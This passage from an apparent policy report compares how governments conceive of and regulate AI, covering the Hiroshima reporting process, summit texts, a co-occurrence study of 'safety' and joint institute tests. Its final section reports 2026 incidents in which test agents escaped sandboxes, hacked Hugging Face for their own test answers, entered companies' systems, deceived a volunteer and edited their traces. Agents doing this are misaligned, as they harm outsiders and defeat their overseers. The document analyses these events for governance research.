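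Japan could lead the talks without sharing the worry. A chair needs a text that everybody can sign, and this line placed little burden on Japanese companies. It applies to developers of the most advanced systems, most of them foreign, and they need only consider the risk "as appropriate". The idea was also not new in Japan, where a ministry had included controllability in its draft guidelines of 2017.

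A second paper, CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, gives a reason not to describe Japan as seeing AI as a tool. It contends that the EU treats AI strictly as a human tool, and so sees a danger in AI that evaluates people, while Japan is more comfortable with people and machines on the same level. That may be right about attitudes, but it doesn't explain why the code mentions testing whether AI systems copy themselves, since people at ease with machines have less reason to test for that. It also explains little about Japan's rules. Leading the process seems not to have changed the idea behind those rules, since the 2025 national AI plan still left out loss of control.

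### Thirty-nine questions

G7 governments had promised in the code to develop ways of monitoring how it was applied. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, ministers meeting in Trento committed to doing so with the OECD's help, and the OECD tested a questionnaire that summer. The reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025. Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use advanced AI answer the questions, and the OECD publishes the answers on its website.

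*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) presents a study of the first 24 reports under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) and a survey of 110 people who work on AI. The original reporting framework had 39 questions in seven sections: identifying risks, managing them, transparency, governance, marking AI content, safety research, and benefits to society. It set no page limit or fixed format, and respondents could mark a question as not applicable.

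The reports varied accordingly. Bogen and colleagues list lengths from nine pages to Microsoft's 60. Anthropic sent ten pages, and a South Korean preparatory school sent 14. Length is a poor guide to content, because about a third of the respondents relied heavily on links to other documents. The links also make the reports hard to compare, and a company can change a linked page without changing its report.

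The OECD's list of published reports shows who has taken part:

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, to 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Others | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of a new version of the questionnaire, which probably explains why ten reports came from France. Japan had promoted the process from the start. Companies apparently take part when their own government cares about the process. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years. Meta and xAI have not reported, and neither has any organisation listed under the United Kingdom or China. The lack of British reports is odd, because the United Kingdom signed the code and runs the best-known testing institute. Google, which owns the London-based DeepMind,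 did report.

### What the reports show

In its summary of the first analysis of the early reports, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust, and that many organisations were using more sophisticated methods, such as adversarial testing and AI tools that help people understand how a model behaves.

Bogen and colleagues were less satisfied. Most organisations did not separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. They described red teaming but seldom gave error rates or test scores. This was partly because of the questions, many of which covered whether an organisation did something but not how. A company could answer that it had a privacy policy without explaining how it kept personal details out of its training data.

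The developers under the most public scrutiny had the most to report but sometimes gave the least detail, pointing readers to documents they had written for other purposes. Telecoms operators and IT firms described thorough procedures but engaged little with the risks of frontier models. They mostly fitted AI into their existing ethics committees and security rules, as they would any other office tool. The line about self-copying models, the most unusual thing in the code, is therefore relevant to only a few respondents, who chose what to reveal.

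In a wider study, *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for mentions of 24 AI risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Companies that can choose which risks to discuss therefore seem to prefer harms that the conceptions of AI as a tool or a product already cover. The sample includes only listed companies, so it omits several leading developers, and a company may manage a risk that it never mentions.

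### What nobody checks

The OECD does not review or verify the reports before publishing them, so a false answer would stay on the website until somebody outside the company noticed. The OECD warns that taking part does not certify that a company complies with the code or any other rules.

If the maker of the office agent that deleted five years of customer records filed a report, the report could accurately describe the company's tests, incident team and policy on warning customers without mentioning the deletion, because the questions concern an organisation's practices more than particular events. A reader would learn that the company had procedures, but would need the logs, the model or a former employee to find out whether they worked.

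There is a good reason not to check the reports. Bogen and colleagues found that the open format let very different organisations take part, and a company that expected an audit might not volunteer. University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the participants, and their proposal to score or rank the reports met objections. But without checks, careful companies gain little over careless ones, because outsiders cannot tell their reports apart.

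Other approaches don't require full audits. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies on their July 2023 promises by what they have made public, such as the results of adversarial testing. The scores still rely on companies' own figures, but a missing result counts against the company. Researchers cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) argue for third-party audits.

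### More members and smaller firms

Japan has also looked for support outside the G7. On 2 May 2024 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group with 49 countries and regions, mostly OECD members, according to CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*. *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, gives the membership as 66 by March 2026, when members met in Tokyo for the second time. A parallel Partners' Community of companies and international organisations, which encourages developers to file reports, had 38 members.

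Joining the Friends Group requires little of its members, who support the spirit of the process and carry out the group's action plan voluntarily (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). CSIS also sees a diplomatic purpose, because Japan wants closer ties with developing countries while China seeks more influence there. The Friends Group is therefore better evidence of Japan's reach than of any change in how members govern AI.

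On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire. It separates model developers, companies that build applications, and companies that only use AI, so that each answers the questions relevant to it. It also covers AI agents. Respondents can refer to testing tools in an OECD catalogue, which should make some answers more concrete. More than 50 organisations pledged to report, but fewer than half had done so by 19 November. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral AI were among those that had not. The OECD accepts reports at any time.

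The change makes the process more useful to ordinary businesses but moves it away from its original subject, since the G7 wrote the code for developers of the most advanced systems. Most of the growth in reports comes from organisations that use AI as a tool. The 2026 reports include one from RATP, which runs the Paris metro. A transport company can report a good deal about using AI responsibly, but it can't report on whether a model might copy itself.

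At their June 2026 summit in Evian, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026). Unlike the code, which concerns how developers behave wherever they are, the talks concerned who gets the models. That question matters most to governments that regard AI as a strategic asset.

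### Did the process join up national rules?

Supporters regard the code as a real step towards common rules. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, called the wider package a promising sign of international alignment. There is some evidence for this. Japan's *AI Guidelines for Business* follow the code, and the EU's law names the same risks from models that copy themselves or train others. However, the Commission was helping to write the code while the EU negotiated its law, so either may have influenced the other.

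A developer that sells in Tokyo and Paris can reuse some paragraphs of its Hiroshima report, but it still has to satisfy each government separately. CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* (2024) discussed letting the EU presume that a developer following the G7 code also met the EU's own code of practice. It warned that the G7 had about 11 months to make its text detailed enough. The EU then published a much more detailed code of its own, and the OECD says that a Hiroshima report is not equivalent to compliance with other frameworks. The lawyers Schildkraut and Millar had expressed doubts about agreement between governments in *The Illusion of International Consensus* (2024).

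Critics can also say that the G7 asked companies for what they had already agreed to do. This is largely true of the seven American companies that made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Each commitment has a counterpart among the code's eleven actions, and only the actions on risk management policies, technical standards and data protection are new.

But this objection applies only to those seven. Most of the reporting organisations made no promises to the White House, and Bogen and colleagues found that filling in the questionnaire could help a company find gaps and settle who was responsible for what. The process seems to have helped companies with the least dangerous AI most, and to have done the least for the frontier developers the G7 had in mind.

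CSIS suggests that Japan could use the reporting framework when it investigates advanced models under its AI law. If the planned revision of that law adds penalties for withholding information, Japanese officials could ask a company to back up what it told the OECD.

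## Do governments that sign the same words mean the same thing?

Rich democracies wrote the Hiroshima code among themselves. China and many other countries joined them at a series of AI summits, and delegates at each one tried to agree on a joint text. The summit texts are useful for comparison because governments with different conceptions of AI signed the same sentences.

### Four summits

| Summit | Loss of control | Misuse | Growth | Which of the six signed |
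|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Unintended issues of control" | Intentional misuse, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Countries should consider "pro-innovation" rules | All six |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Models that evade oversight, deceive people or copy themselves without permission | Help with chemical or biological weapons | Innovation is one of three linked goals, beside safety and inclusivity | All except China |
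| Paris, February 2025 | Nothing specific | Risks to reliable information | Wider access, open models, sustainable development | China, the EU, Japan and South Korea |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nothing | Nothing | The main subject: cheaper access, wider use, skills | All six |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) attributes the risks of the most capable models partly to abilities that people do not fully understand. It also describes issues of control related to "alignment with human intent". China and the other signatories accepted this wording, which fits the agent conception. But the declaration also says that governments' approaches might differ with national circumstances and laws, so it did not require any of them to change a rule or run a test.

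"Issues of control" is also loose enough to cover several worries. A British tester could call the office agent's deletion of five years of customer records an issue of control because the model did something its user never intended. An EU lawyer could ask whether the provider had made human oversight possible, and a Chinese regulator could ask whether the agent had exceeded its permissions. All three could sign the Bletchley sentence and then do different work.

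Ministers were much more precise in Seoul. Their statement, published with two texts by national leaders in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), recognised severe risks from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". "Propensity" implies something that acts, because a tool can have capabilities but not a propensity to do one thing rather than another. Yet the same statement described AI as a tool for creative people.

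China's delegates attended the Seoul ministers' meeting but did not join the agreements, MLex (2024) reported. China was also missing from the governments named in the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a separate statement from Bletchley on testing models. The leaders in Seoul promised to protect "democratic values", which may have been hard for Beijing to sign, but the ministers did not use that phrase. The ministers recognised a growing role for governments in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models, and this may have put China off, though that is a guess. Companies from China did sign the voluntary safety commitments that 16 developers made at the same summit, according to the UK Government.

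A government's signature is a poor guide to what it does at home. Japan signed the Seoul sentence about AI evading oversight, but its national AI plan of December 2025 lists no such risk. China did not sign it, yet a Chinese governance framework listed loss of control as a risk four months after Seoul.

The ministers in Seoul also hoped to have proposals ready by the next summit, in Paris, on which model abilities would count as severe risks. The Paris statement contains no such thresholds, and the version on the Prime Minister of Canada's website concentrates on digital divides, open models and the UN's development goals. Neither Britain nor the United States signed it. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported that the Americans gave no immediate reason, while a British spokesperson said the country would only sign what was in its national interest. The US vice president, JD Vance, had told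 the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Three days after the summit ended, Britain removed "safety" from its institute's name.

All six governments came together again in New Delhi. The declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has 92 endorsers, including one UN agency. It does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "misuse". Its passage on security recognises "industry-led voluntary measures", and the schemes it mentions, such as a shared library of testing tools, are also voluntary. The declaration fits the conceptions of AI as a tool and as infrastructure, since it is mostly about getting AI to more people and building the energy and computing systems AI needs.

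The six governments therefore all agreed on only two texts, the 2023 one, which was vague about risk, and the 2026 one, which left risk out. Politics explains some of this. The United States changed presidents between Seoul and Paris. Host countries also have a large say in the agenda, and India wanted a summit about development. But China did not sign the text with the most specific description of AI as something that might act on its own, and no later summit text repeated that description.

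### China's proposals

China began putting forward its own texts in October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley, when Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative calls on developers to always keep AI under human control. It says every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposes exclusive groups that stop others from doing so. It also supports a larger voice for developing countries and United Nations discussions about an international governing body.

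In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping poorer countries build their AI abilities. A year later, in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

Britain and China thus both want people to keep control of AI, but they ask other countries for different things. British officials wanted partners who would test models. Chinese officials wanted fair access to AI, at a time when the United States was restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Access matters most to a government that regards AI as infrastructure, because a country without the infrastructure cannot build anything that depends on it. But a government that wants to weaken export controls also has reason to ask for access, however it views AI.

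### A map of the word "safety"

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) tried to measure such differences. They collected official EU, US and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU AI Act, Biden's Executive Order 14110 and Xi's initiative. They argue that the three governments share a vocabulary but govern different objects, so cooperation fails even when everybody means well.

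They joined phrases such as "conformity assessment" into single terms, then moved a window of 15 terms through the texts one step at a time. For each pair of terms, they counted the windows that contained both and compared the count with chance. The resulting score is called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

P is the share of all windows that contain a term or a pair of terms. A score of 0 means two terms appear together as often as chance predicts, and a score of 1 means they never appear apart. In the EU texts, "safety" appears in 1,626 of about 7,400 windows and "health" appears in 975. By chance, they would appear together in about 213 windows. They appear together in 715, which gives a score of 0.517.

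| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms closest to "safety" (*anquan* in Chinese) | Health (0.517), security (0.319) | Robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | Stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226) |
| Windows with the closest term | 975 | 15 | 135 |
| Of these, windows that also contain "safety" | 715 | 14 | 128 |
| Terms with the strongest links to other well-linked terms | Conformity assessment, notified body | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
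| What Guo and Zhang think the government regulates | A product to certify | A system to optimise | Socio-technical infrastructure |

According to Guo and Zhang, EU officials use "AI safety" to mean whether a product meets standards on health and rights, American officials use it to mean how likely a system is to fail, and Chinese officials use it to mean how a service affects social order. They call this "structural incommensurability", meaning that the three definitions have no common measure, and conclude that technical adjustments alone cannot make the rules compatible.

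Their descriptions of the EU and China are close to the product and infrastructure conceptions. This only weakly confirms those labels, because anyone who studies these governments reads many of the same documents.

### What the counts can support

The American result is the weakest. A word used once appears in 15 windows, because the window moves over it in 15 steps. A word used twice, even side by side, would appear in at least 16. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in exactly 15, so each apparently occurs only once in the whole American sample. "Robustness" shares 14 of its windows with "safety", so the two words were next to each other. The column headings in this table are in the wrong order, and these counts follow the only order that reproduces the published scores. Guo and Zhang's finding that Americans understand safety as an engineering property therefore depends on a word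 or two in one or two places.

The sample is also out of date, so even a sound count would describe a policy that the American government has since abandoned. The only American document named is Biden's order, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. The most frequent American term, with 209 uses, is "automated system", the language of Biden-era work on discrimination such as the 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. "Bias" and "discrimination" are among the best-connected terms, and "dominance" is not on the list.

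The link between safety and health in the EU mostly reflects lawyers' drafting habits. The AI Act repeatedly refers to harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, a formula with roots in EU product law. That origin is informative, but the formula lists health and safety as separate things to protect, so it does not show that officials understand one in terms of the other.

In the Chinese texts, *anquan* appears in 2,294 of about 6,200 windows, so most words occur near it some of the time. "Rights and interests" appears in 75 windows, all of which contain *anquan*. "Stability" appears in 135, of which 128 contain *anquan*. Yet "stability" scores higher, because the formula gives the more frequent word a higher score when both are nearly always close to a common one. The ranking therefore does not justify Guo and Zhang's conclusion that *anquan* is in practice synonymous with keeping social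 order.

They also call *anquan* a "super-node" that connects technical terms with political ones. But in their appendix, "safety" has 14 of a possible 49 links in all three networks. They measure how often a term lies on the shortest path between two others, as a connecting term should. On that measure, *anquan* scores 0.051, about the same as the American "safety" at 0.050 and far below the Chinese word for "algorithm" at 0.286.

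The window is also a problem. Guo and Zhang set it at 15 terms to match the length of a complex policy clause. But the AI Act alone contains far more than 7,400 words, so they must have removed most words before counting. Fifteen of the remaining terms could span several sentences, so two terms in the same window may have little to do with each other.

Even perfect counts of the words that appear near "safety" would not show whether governments mean the same thing by it, because a word can appear near different words and still have the same meaning. One city's fire code may mention safety mostly beside exits and another's mostly beside sprinklers, though both mean safety from fire. To show that governments mean different things, a researcher would have to find a case that one counts as unsafe and another does not.

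The findings about procedure are more reliable. "Conformity assessment" occurs 77 times in the EU sample, and "content" and "labelling" occur 73 and 58 times in the Chinese one. These terms correspond to work that officials and companies do, such as certifying a hiring program or filing a chatbot with regulators. Guo and Zhang warn, however, that policy texts describe an ideal and that enforcement may differ.

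### Ten institutes try to agree

The international network of AI safety institutes provides cases that a count of words cannot, because its members had to decide together whether particular model answers were safe. Leaders in Seoul had announced their ambition to build such a network. Institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, according to its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

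China was not among the network's ten original members, partly because its counterpart, CnAISDA, was not set up until three months later. But the network still had the same ten members in 2026, and it is unclear whether China asked to join or anyone invited it.

The members have published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot, in November 2024. The second, on languages and cybersecurity, followed in February 2025, and the third, on AI agents, in July 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language test in the most detail.

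Singapore's institute led the exercise, in which nine members, not including the United States, tested two models with downloadable weights in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, in which a user tries to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The institutes took the prompts from an industry consortium, Meta and a Japanese research institute, and produced more than 6,000 new translations. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its judgements.

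On average, people accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. But the models protected privacy less well in English than in other languages.

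The disagreements between judges are more useful than the scores for the question of shared meaning. Human judges and the judging model disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model gave a warning and then explained what the test needs. The judging model accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human judge rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the user.

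The institutes also had to settle differences among themselves. Vij and colleagues report that they discussed and refined their definitions of safety during the exercise, and added a "not applicable" category for answers that fitted neither label. They left open whether a detailed factual description of a crime amounts to helping someone commit it.

Canada's institute, which judged the Cantonese answers, found a case where the law changed the result. One prompt, meant to test misuse, depended on whether T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was under copyright. The poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016 but is still in force in Britain, so the same answer could be harmless in Canada and unsafe in Britain.

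Guo and Zhang's theory predicts this sort of case, but the outcome counts against their pessimism. The Canadian testers spotted the problem, explained it and advised the network to choose prompts with local law in mind. Technical adjustment can show where two copyright laws differ, even though it cannot make them identical, and a government can then interpret a foreign test result correctly.

### Who defined the harm?

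A sceptic could object that the institutes agreed on Singapore's definitions. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed every member's published role in all three exercises and found that the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the language test, members discussed the categories of harm together, but Singapore wrote the guide for judging answers and the program that calculated the scores.

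Other members had smaller roles. The EU AI Office has stronger legal powers than any other member, but in the agent exercise it ran tests that others had designed. Japan repeated the Japanese language tests with slightly different computing arrangements. Kenya designed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent exercise, but the lead institute ran them and scored them with its own instruments. Adan and colleagues found no sign that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of the three exercises. They note that the records do not show whether the two countries chose this or had no alternative.

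The division of work weakens the case that members meant the same thing, but doesn't eliminate it. Members who disagreed with Singapore's guide could say so, and the human judges often overruled the machine. But an institute may use another's definition for a few weeks just to cooperate. It would be stronger evidence if an institute adopted the definition for its own domestic work.

The choice of topics is a bigger limitation. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the agent exercise covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity, and its main purpose was to work out how to test agents. All of these harms would worry a government that sees AI as a tool or a product. Neither exercise set out to measure whether a model evades human oversight, the risk ministers had carefully described in Seoul. The United States did not take part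 in the agent exercise.

These tests also provide little evidence about China, because Singapore and Australia tested answers in Mandarin without any Chinese institute taking part. China's standard for chatbots covers privacy and intellectual property too, so Chinese testers would probably have recognised much of the exercise. But they would have noticed that it lacked the questions about the political system that the Chinese standard requires. Nobody has yet compared the two sets of tests with both groups of testers present.

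### A network without "safety" in its name

In December 2025 members met in San Diego and renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the need for testing to keep pace with the technology, and adds that public trust is vital to the adoption of AI. It does not mention American preferences, but both Britain and the United States had taken "safety" out of their own institutes' names earlier that year. Every member could accept the new name, since governments that see AI as a tool, a product or a potential agent all have reasons to measure it.

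Governments have since come closer to agreement on measurement than on danger. The network met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guide to good practice, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide covers how independent testers should choose what to test, make results comparable, draw out a model's best performance and keep records. Testers in different countries who follow it should be able to use each other's results. It does not cover what level of ability is too dangerous, which ministers had hoped to work out before the Paris summit.

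The joint tests show that specialists from nine governments could agree on what counts as a harmful answer in a few familiar areas, once they had argued over real examples. Their governments might still draw different conclusions from a bad result. An EU official could use it to open an investigation, a Japanese official to revise a guide, and a British official to warn a minister.

In 2026 two members, the institutes of Singapore and South Korea, tested whether agents leak data when nobody is attacking them, using 12 routine tasks such as onboarding a new employee. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) explains that each institute developed its own scenarios, software and scoring criteria, and that they published both sets of results. Readers can therefore compare how the two governments' testers judged the same kind of leak, which they could not do with a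 single scorecard.

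## How governments responded when AI agents acted beyond their tests

Testers from nine governments could agree on what counted as a harmful answer once they had real examples to discuss. Governments got real examples of worse behaviour in the summer of 2026, when agents from several developers went beyond their tests and broke into other organisations' systems, and agents that UK AISI was testing acted against real people.

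If conceptions of AI guide policy more than the facts do, the six governments should have responded to this news differently from one another. This is only a rough test, because even governments with identical ideas about AI would have had different things to do. The developers were all American, at least one victim had customers in the EU, and the British government had run one of the tests itself.

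### What happened

The Next Web reported that OpenAI had confirmed the best-known case in July. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) added a Google case in September.

| Who ran the test | When it became public | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Left a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to get the hidden answers to their own test |
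| Anthropic | Summer | Reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations |
| UK AISI | August | Used the internet access that testers had allowed to deceive people and offer malicious code to a public software project |
| Google | 18 September | Entered the systems of three real companies after guessing login details that the model took to be part of the test |

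No tester had told an agent to attack these outsiders, so it is hard to describe the agents as misused tools. But they were not pursuing purposes of their own either. UK AISI concluded that its agents acted as they did to finish the task it had set. This fits the OECD's view that an AI system's goals always originate with a human, since people chose the goal and the agents found means that nobody had approved. A government could therefore keep almost any idea it already had of what AI is.

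### UK AISI's own incident

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing two simulated computer networks in which an agent had to solve a security problem, such as finding protected data. It ran seven models 122 times in total. Testers had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking, to see the most that a capable attacker could do with each model.

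On 28 July, security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They found that an agent had offered malicious code to a real software project and invented several identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. When somebody publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. UK AISI found no evidence of real harm, but admitted that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

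The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none. The runs were not independent, so these figures are not reliable rates of misbehaviour. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same problem, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

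The test also had faults. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the problem by permitted means, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had all the instructions they needed. The institute could not say to what extent the agents believed the test was fictional.

Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended the runs and isolated the machines. They also cut off colleagues' access to the most capable models. They notified GitHub, which hosted the software project, and planned an outside review by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. By 1 October UK AISI had resumed most of the testing it had paused, although its announcement mentioned "the work that remains".

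Under the new safeguards, testers must now justify giving an agent internet access, which had been the default in these cyber tests. Software is to monitor each test live and block actions outside the test's scope, whereas the old monitoring detected them only afterwards. Staff are also to check that a task can be solved in the intended way, and to search past tests for similar behaviour that was missed.

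A chemistry laboratory would respond to a leak in much the same way, so this response did not depend on seeing AI as an agent. The assumption behind the safeguards shows that view more clearly. Testers had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because this seemed unnecessary with models that developers had trained to behave well. The institute now wants containment that works even if a model tests its limits. On 23 October UK AISI also published a study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did, a question people don't ask about ordinary tools.

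But the institute's conception of AI had not prevented the incident, which suggests that an institution can hold an idea for years before the idea changes its everyday routines. No other body among the six governments had done more to study AI as a potential agent, and in March the institute had released a test of whether agents can break out of sealed environments. Yet four months later it was still giving agents open internet access. It said it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not reassessed it quickly enough.

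### Questions from Brussels

The EU was slow to react in public. At the end of July the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained that Europe's response to the Hugging Face attack "has been silence", as Soares reported. The complaint was a little unfair, because the Commission could not investigate model developers until 2 August, and its procedural rules took effect on 10 August.

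The Commission first used its powers later that month, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* ("EU asks AI developers to detail their security practices"). It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the aim was to prevent "humans or AI" from stealing a model. The conception of AI as a product does not obviously account for the possibility that a model could steal itself.

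In the same period, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. So even just after the incidents, more companies had to answer questions about copyright, an ordinary product duty, than about the security of their models.

On 9 October, Virkkunen gave more detail to the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The European Commission had called the special meeting to discuss "incidents of loss of control of models" and AI that improves itself. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the questions included whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of. The experts told Virkkunen that many incidents may go unreported, and that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives. UK AISI's directors made similar points when they wrote to the British prime minister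 in November.

Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's attacks. Both companies had already voluntarily supplied documents, which the office had found insufficient. It is unclear whether these questions were the August requests or a later round.

By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

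If the Commission opens proceedings, it must follow the steps in its August regulation, summarised on the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The company can read the file and respond in writing to preliminary findings before the Commission can impose a fine. The regulation also covers how a developer must give officials technical access to a model and how the Commission chooses outside experts.

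The AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 38 in its safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed adding 38 staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Two investigations of this size would occupy a good part of the Office's current staff.

### Does the AI Act reach into the test laboratory?

The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the attacks happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters had never envisaged agents escaping from tests (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

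Product law can apply only from the point of sale because a prototype rarely hurts outsiders. But an agent with a network connection can hurt people on another continent while its makers are still deciding whether to sell it. OpenAI's models harmed Hugging Face before it could have bought that version.

Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as a product that its developer has put into service, and the Act's wording supports that view. The definition, which Pistillo quotes, requires a provider to supply the system for use in the EU "for its intended purpose". OpenAI did not supply its agents to Hugging Face, and breaking into other companies was not the agents' purpose.

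A Commission official, speaking anonymously, made the narrower argument to Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act during tests, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good reason to have a law on such escapes, but it does not show that the Act covers them. An attack that affects companies in the EU market is not the same as placing a model on that market. Governments also regulate virus laboratories before anything escapes, and the official had ruled out enforcing the Act at that stage.

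The Commission's position has a better argument behind it. According to Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report, people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Pistillo distinguishes whether the Act covers a model that a company only uses internally from what a developer must do before releasing a model that the Act does cover. Under the Code of Practice, developers of covered models also assess risks during development, so the break-in could be evidence of a breach that began earlier, when the developer failed to consider that its model might get out.

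The argument is strongest for a model that was already on sale, because the exemption covers only testing done before a model goes on sale. One of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already available in the EU, further tests on it would not be exempt. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a new version, and lawyers would then have to settle how much a model must change to count as new. The EU already faces a similar question about which software updates count as significant.

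OpenAI has acted as though the Act might be relevant. Euractiv had earlier reported that the company notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act. That is weak evidence of what the law means, since a careful company may notify a regulator just to be safe.

The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that on 9 October Virkkunen called Europe's existing rules perfectly adequate for rogue agents. If Scannell is right, those rules do not cover the incidents that prompted the question. The Commission therefore has an interest in reading the Act broadly that courts may not share.

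The gap, if there is one, comes from how the EU drafted this law, not from a limit on what laws can do. Pistillo notes that a 2025 California law expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Liability law could also help, because a claim for damages need not depend on whether the product was on sale. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about renewed calls for EU rules on AI liability after an earlier proposal was withdrawn.

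### The United States and Asia

The US issued its order on early access to models in June, before the incidents. The White House and AI companies reached a voluntary accord afterward. In July, some lawmakers proposed requiring developers to build in a way to shut models down. A legal nonprofit sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report relayed by Bot Mutiny. Virkkunen spoke in Dublin the same day about the EU's requests to the same companies for much the same information. The FTC's step looks much more European, even though the two regulators work under different laws and their governments disagree about regulating AI.

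Japan's response is harder to separate from its existing policy. Prime Minister Takaichi promised to review the AI law before OpenAI confirmed the attack on Hugging Face, so the planned penalties continue that policy. They would still address a weakness that the incidents exposed. Outsiders learned of these cases largely because the organisations that ran the tests disclosed them, and a government that cannot compel answers depends on such organisations to keep doing so.

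In South Korea, critics cited the escapes in the budget debate, but in its November principles the strategy committee still preferred clarifying existing duties over adding new ones.

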